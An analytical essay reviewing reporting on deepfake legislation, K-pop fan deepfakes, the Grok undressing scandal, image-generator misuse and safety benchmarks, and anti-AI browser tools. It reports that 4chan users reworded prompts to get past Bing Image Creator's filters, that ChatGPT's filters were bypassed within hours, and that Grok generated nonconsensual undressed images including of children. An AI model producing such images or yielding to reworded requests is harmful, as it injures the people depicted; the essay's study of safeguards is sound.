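EFF objected in January 2024 that the No AI FRAUD Act was broad enough to cover docudramas, parodies and political cartoons. The sponsors had included a free speech defence, but it left a judge to weigh the public's interest in the work against the owner's interest in the likeness. A comedian planning a fake video of a senator could not know in advance how a judge would rule, and might drop the idea to avoid a lawsuit.

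Platforms would have even less reason to take the risk, because a company that can owe $750,000 for leaving something up and nothing for taking it down will tend to remove whatever people complain about, including satire. The 48-hour rule creates a similar incentive. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that a few senators had raised First Amendment concerns about the NO FAKES Act but believed they could resolve them before the full Senate voted.

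The best reply is to write narrower laws. In *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that worries about online censorship, supports the bill because it is so specific. It applies only to sexually explicit fakes, and only to people who knew or ignored that the person depicted had not consented. Very little political argument depends on publishing realistic nudes of people without their consent.

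Minnesota took the opposite approach and banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Its chatbot Grok had caused an outcry around the turn of the year by producing images of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undressed at users' request. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for such tools, but he thinks xAI has a good case because the law is "ridiculously overbroad". A legislature could respond by banning only products that exist solely to undress people, the kind Goldberg described to Rose. That would be easier to defend in court, but it wouldn't cover Grok, which has many other uses.

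### K-pop fans and social shaming

In her 2026 article on K-pop, Rose wrote about fans who use AI to make videos of themselves kissing and cuddling their idols. Many of these videos aren't sexually explicit, so neither the DEFIANCE Act nor the Take It Down Act would cover them. Other fans were still upset. One posted redacted screenshots of a video in which an underage member of the boy group CORTIS appears to hug a fan and kiss her on the cheek. The fan who posted them wrote that the idols "didn't consent to this" and that tolerating it would lead to worse. Another thought the ease of AI was part of the problem, because the skill and work that Photoshop requires give the person making a picture "some level of mental buffer".

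Sarah Keith, the academic whom Rose interviewed, told 404 Media that fans have always invented stories about idols. In her view, the difference now is that the results are convincing enough to look as if the idol took part, and fans can make them in large volumes. This explains well why a realistic video can damage a reputation when a short story doesn't, but it doesn't fully explain what the fans object to. A label saying "made with AI" would keep viewers from being fooled, but the fan who complained about consent would presumably still mind.

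Some fans blamed the industry. One wrote that labels had spent years encouraging fans to live out romantic fantasies about idols and should not be surprised by the result. The labels are in an awkward position. In March, OA Entertainment, which represents Jennie of Blackpink, threatened civil and criminal proceedings over violations of her rights, in a statement that Rose read as alluding to AI. Members of BTS and Tomorrow X Together have also spoken out against AI imitations of artists. But SM Entertainment, one of Korea's biggest labels, calls generative AI a core part of its strategy and has released a fully AI-generated video for the group Aespa. Another group, GLXE, has no human members. Keith thinks this is because labels protect their artists as an investment, while fans are more likely to defend them as people.

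Rose concluded that social shaming was one of the only effective deterrents, given the lack of technical and legal safeguards. Her claim about legal safeguards is too sweeping, since South Korea made it a crime in 2024 even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. It is closer to the truth for the hugging and kissing videos, which most such laws don't cover.

Rose reports that fans are angry and say so, but she doesn't give an example of anyone who stopped making deepfakes because of shaming. It seems plausible that shaming would work on a fan who wants to stay welcome among other fans. It is much less likely to work on the people who made the Swift images, which a study reported by The New York Times traced to a recurring challenge on the message board 4chan. A more shocking picture would presumably have earned more admiration there.

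The Grok affair was a test of shaming on a far larger scale. Masnick recounted that while the trend was spreading, Musk had Grok put his own face on a picture of Ben Affleck in a bikini and commented "perfect". Musk announced that users would "suffer consequences" only after more and more news outlets pointed out that they were doing this to children. Police have since arrested people for using Grok to produce child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X. Several people are suing xAI over images made without their consent, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of its own users. Public anger probably helped bring some of this about, but much of the pressure came from police and courts. Masnick still thinks people who use such tools deserve to be shunned, and that the norm is "still catching up to the technology".

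## Who is responsible for preventing misuse

Shaming and lawsuits come after someone has made a harmful picture. In an October 2023 Vice article, Rose and Jordan Pearson wanted companies to act before releasing their tools.

That week, people had been using Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which ran on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, to put cartoon characters into scenes of terrorism and political violence. Motherboard's reporters tried it too and easily generated images of children's characters carrying rifles, plotting a murder, and working as guards at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. Meta's sticker tool produced armed cartoon characters as well as the naked Trudeau.

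Microsoft replied that some people were using the tool in unintended ways, that it was adding filters, and that it had "nearly 350 people working on responsible AI". Just over a third of them, about 120, did so full time. Microsoft didn't say how many had worked on the image tool. Rose and Pearson pointed out that the company had recently laid off its entire ethics and society team, though it still had an Office of Responsible AI. Meta sent a stock statement saying that its models could return "inaccurate or inappropriate outputs" and didn't answer questions about its safety practices.

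404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* described an organised campaign with a visual guide to making racist pictures, captioning them and posting them on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) found 254 posts with the Bing tool's address on 4chan's politics board in the first days of October, about a week after Microsoft began using OpenAI's new DALL-E 3 model.

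### Guns without safeties

Rose and Pearson's argument has three premises:

1. The companies could foresee that people would misuse these tools.
2. The tools lacked even obvious defences.
3. The companies released them anyway.

They conclude that the companies share the blame with the users.

The first premise is hard to dispute. In December 2022, Rose had reported in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* that people got around ChatGPT's filters within hours of its release. OpenAI had expected misuse of its image generators too. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), when OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, blocked celebrities' names and had outsiders test the model.

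However, those precautions count against the second premise. Bing Image Creator also had filters, and the 4chan users had to reword their requests to get past them. It would be more accurate to call its defences weak. The software would surely have failed a test suggested by a Bluesky user whom Rose and Pearson quoted, in which a company gives any new AI software to internet trolls for 24 hours and releases it only if the company can live with the results.

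Elon Musk and the investor Mike Solana dismissed the concern as something journalists had invented. They were partly right, because Motherboard's reporters had made some of the cartoons themselves to write about them, but no journalist organised the 4chan campaign. Rose and Pearson granted that racists will use whatever tools they can find, but compared the dismissal to "guns don't kill people, people kill people" and added that "the guns are being sold without safeties".

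The gun comparison doesn't fit Microsoft very well. A safety catch prevents accidents but doesn't stop an owner who wants to shoot somebody, and the 4chan users acted deliberately. Microsoft also had far more control than a gun seller. It made each picture on its own computers when someone asked for it, and it could refuse the request or close the account, so if anything the comparison understates its responsibility. A developer that releases an open-weight model is more like a gun seller, because it can't control what people do with the model afterwards.

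### Who is harmed

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the misuse harms someone. Stella Biderman, a researcher at the AI group EleutherAI, told Motherboard that the key question was "who, if anyone, is harmed". She saw no harm in giving people silly, unrealistic stickers they had asked for. She did see possible harm in repeatedly showing violent or sexual material to people who weren't looking for it, and in realistic pictures that could serve as revenge porn.

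The OECD, an international organisation that monitors AI incidents, took a similar view in *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023). It classed the cartoons as a hazard because nobody had reported any direct harm. Rose and Pearson called many of the pictures hilarious and "not particularly harmful". By Biderman's test, the examples that open their article are weak, but the racist campaign is a strong one because its organisers wanted to show the pictures to people who hadn't asked to see them.

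Biderman also said that general-purpose models "cannot be made safe", because what is safe in a primary school may differ from what is safe elsewhere. Rose and Pearson agreed that safeguards against every definition of unsafe content were "effectively impossible". That seems to excuse the companies, since it would be unfair to blame Microsoft for failing to do the impossible.

The two claims are compatible if they refer to different amounts of protection. No company can block everything that anyone might consider unsafe, but it can block much of what almost everyone condemns, such as sexual fakes of real people. A company is at fault if it skips affordable steps that would do so.

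Biderman has since taken a similar position in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, which she wrote with six others. The paper accepts that there are no perfect defences against sexual deepfakes from open-weight models, but holds that developers who release such models without proper precautions "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm". It also answers the objection that abusers will find another tool. When search engines removed links to pirated material, legal sales rose by 11 to 14%, although determined pirates could still find it. Many people who make fake nudes are minors, and some of them will presumably give up if making one takes an evening's work.

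Rose and Pearson never said how much protection is enough. The answer depends on what safeguards can achieve and what they cost.

### How well safeguards work

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator several times on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They gave each version 9,000 prompts designed to produce unsafe images and 1,000 innocent ones. The share of unsafe results was 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, and still 16.6% when none were. In every version, only about 1% of the innocent prompts produced unsafe images. Filtering unsafe images out of the training data did not measurably reduce image quality.

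A developer therefore has little excuse for not filtering its training data, but filtering alone leaves a lot of unsafe output. This supports both of Rose and Pearson's claims and fits Thiel's point that a model can combine things it learned from separate, harmless pictures.

Companies that run a generator on their own servers can add further checks, but these miss a lot too. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 15 models that handle both text and pictures, and had three AI models judge the replies. When asked for a picture, GPT-5 gave unsafe output 26.4% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 44.0%, and the open-weight Qwen-Image 73.1%. When asked for text alone, GPT-5 did so only 6.2% of the time. OpenAI evidently knows how to make a model refuse harmful requests, but has done this less thoroughly for pictures.

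In March 2025 OpenAI moved closer to Biderman's test. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was replacing "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" with an approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. That approach works only if the safeguards can identify which pictures would cause harm.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image generators, from companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI, with 669 requests for pictures that may look innocent but would help someone deceive or hurt people. These included forged records, fake app screens and a cheerful poster with dangerous medical advice. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average, and the strictest, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, refused about 36 of the 669. A forged medical record can do much more damage than a cartoon mouse with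 a rifle, so it is a mistake for safeguards to screen mainly for shocking content.

Better detection is possible, and companies can't claim otherwise. Existing safety detectors that looked only at the finished pictures caught between 1.6% and 44% of a sample of the harmful ones. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check each picture against explicit conditions, such as whether it would really help someone do harm, it caught 90.8%. It raised no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 wrongly blocked pictures in every million harmless ones. Companies would have to weigh those errors against the better detection.

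*CuRSE-Bench* (2026) also supports Biderman's point about different contexts. It tested five open-weight generators with harmful prompts that depend on knowledge of a particular culture and with more general ones. The culture-specific prompts got past both the text and the image filter 94 to 98% of the time, compared with 84 to 91% for the general ones. The filters did terribly on both, but a filter designed around one culture's taboos will work least well for people from other cultures.

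### Why open-weight models are harder to control

A company that runs an image generator on its own service can check requests, check pictures before users see them, and ban people who repeatedly try to misuse it. An open-weight model can run on the user's own computer, where the company can't enforce these safeguards. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with a filter for explicit pictures, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off.

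Once users download a model, the only safeguards that remain are changes to the model itself, and users can partly undo those. Friedrich and colleagues found that further training on only safe pictures raised unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points in the version first trained on clean data. They also found that the share of unsafe output rose by about six percentage points a year across 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026.

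A developer can still make a difference, as Stability AI did when it trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove adult content. On CivitAI, a site where people share models and pictures, Kamachee and colleagues found more than 179,000 search hits for explicit images from the 1.x versions and 128 from the 2.x versions. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because 2.x was less popular overall. A fairer comparison is the ratio of explicit to ordinary models that people had made, which was 49 to 100 for models based on 1.x and 20 to 100 for those based on 2.x.

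Makers of video generators don't seem to have learned much from this. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports on ten popular open-weight generators and found little or nothing in most of them about preventing sexual deepfakes. None mentioned testing what happens when users retrain the model on harmful material. The researchers wrote to all ten developers, and one replied. The others may have taken precautions without publishing them, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

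A company that runs a model on its own servers has fewer excuses for failing to prevent misuse, though the Grok affair showed that such a company can still be careless.

### Refusing the tools

Rose's more recent articles are about people who would rather not use generative AI at all. She had doubts about text generators from the start. In the Vice article on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, she reported that moderators had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because they looked right but were often wrong. She wrote that such systems were "not actually intelligent" and compared them to a "parlor trick". This was a fair warning about the ChatGPT of 2022, but it is badly out of date for today's chatbots, which can write working software and have written part of a tool meant to sabotage them.

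That tool is Sam Lavigne's Slow LLM, a browser extension that makes replies from ChatGPT and Claude arrive very slowly by changing the function a web page uses to fetch data. Another version works on a whole home, school or office network and also slows Grok and Gemini. In 404 Media's *This Web Tool Sabotages AI Chatbots By Making Them Really, Really Slow*, Lavigne told Rose that he had used Claude for some of the code until Slow LLM began to work and he had to finish on his own.

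Lavigne wants to put "friction" back because he thinks people who hand difficult tasks to a chatbot stop learning and forget what they already knew. His objection holds up better today than Rose's from 2022, since people are more likely to depend on a chatbot that is usually right. But his evidence is mostly what he has seen among students and acquaintances. Popular Science's *How to glimpse a pre-AI internet* mentions an MIT study that suggested using chatbots to write essays may weaken memory. This gives his view some support, but only for one kind of task.

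Slow LLM is also hard to reconcile with Rose's concern for consent. Its website invites people to install it on "the computer of a loved one", and Lavigne said he was thinking about trying it on "unwitting subjects". Rose reported this as mischief and didn't object, but someone who secretly slows down a colleague's software is making a decision the colleague should make.

Tega Brain's Slop Evader affects only the person who installs it. It limits searches on seven sites, including YouTube and Reddit, to material from before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Brain said that synthetic media had created mistrust and that searching only older material was "the simplest, dumbest way" to refuse it. In extracts published in Slashdot's *Browser Extension 'Slop Evader' Lets You Surf the Web Like It's 2022*, Rose called it a "scorched earth approach" that virtually guarantees results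 free of AI-made junk. That claim is slightly overstated, because DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were already producing images months before the cut-off.

Users can't find anything current with *Slop Evader*, including Rose's article about it. Mozilla's page for the tool showed about 5,200 Firefox users, a respectable number for an artwork but very small for a boycott. Brain doesn't present it as a solution. She hopes it will make people ask how they can refuse AI-made material together, and that public pressure will lead search engines to offer filters. DuckDuckGo already lets users hide AI images.

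In July 2026, Rose joined a protest march in New York, which she described in 404 Media's *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again*. About a hundred people in gnome hats put OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on mock trial and then stamped on a giant cardboard phone. The march was part of a week of free events that the organisers had advertised without social media. Rose wrote that these new Luddites want to build ways of meeting and organising that don't depend on big tech companies, rather than abandon technology entirely.

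She admired their sense of fun but wondered how a movement can grow while it avoids the usual means of mass communication, and whether advertisers will turn it into a fashion for old gadgets. A bigger difficulty is that the movement has little leverage, because a cardboard phone costs OpenAI nothing. The original Luddites, English textile workers of the early 19th century, smashed their employers' machines. They lost in the end, but the destruction pushed some factories to restore their wages for a time, according to an article from RIT, a university in New York State.

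Refusing to use a tool also does little to protect people from others who use it. The schoolgirl whose classmate made a fake nude of her may never have used an image generator, and her refusal wouldn't have stopped him. The illustrator whose watercolour is in a training dataset can't remove it by installing a browser extension. Only the companies, the sites that distribute models and the law can do much for either of them.

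Refusal also has a downside, because many people enjoy and benefit from these tools. UTS (2025), an Australian university that was worried about deepfakes, reported that OpenAI's new image generator brought ChatGPT a claimed million new users in one hour. Rettberg (2023), in *Cyborg Authorship*, acknowledged the ethical problems of chatbots but also saw new opportunities for writers and artists to work with them. Jang argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what everyone else may create, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) singled out this point for agreement.

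These benefits are a good reason not to secretly slow down a whole school's chatbots, but a much weaker reason to leave out safeguards. Blocking requests to forge medical records doesn't hurt someone who wants an illustration for a poem, as long as the filter can distinguish the two requests.
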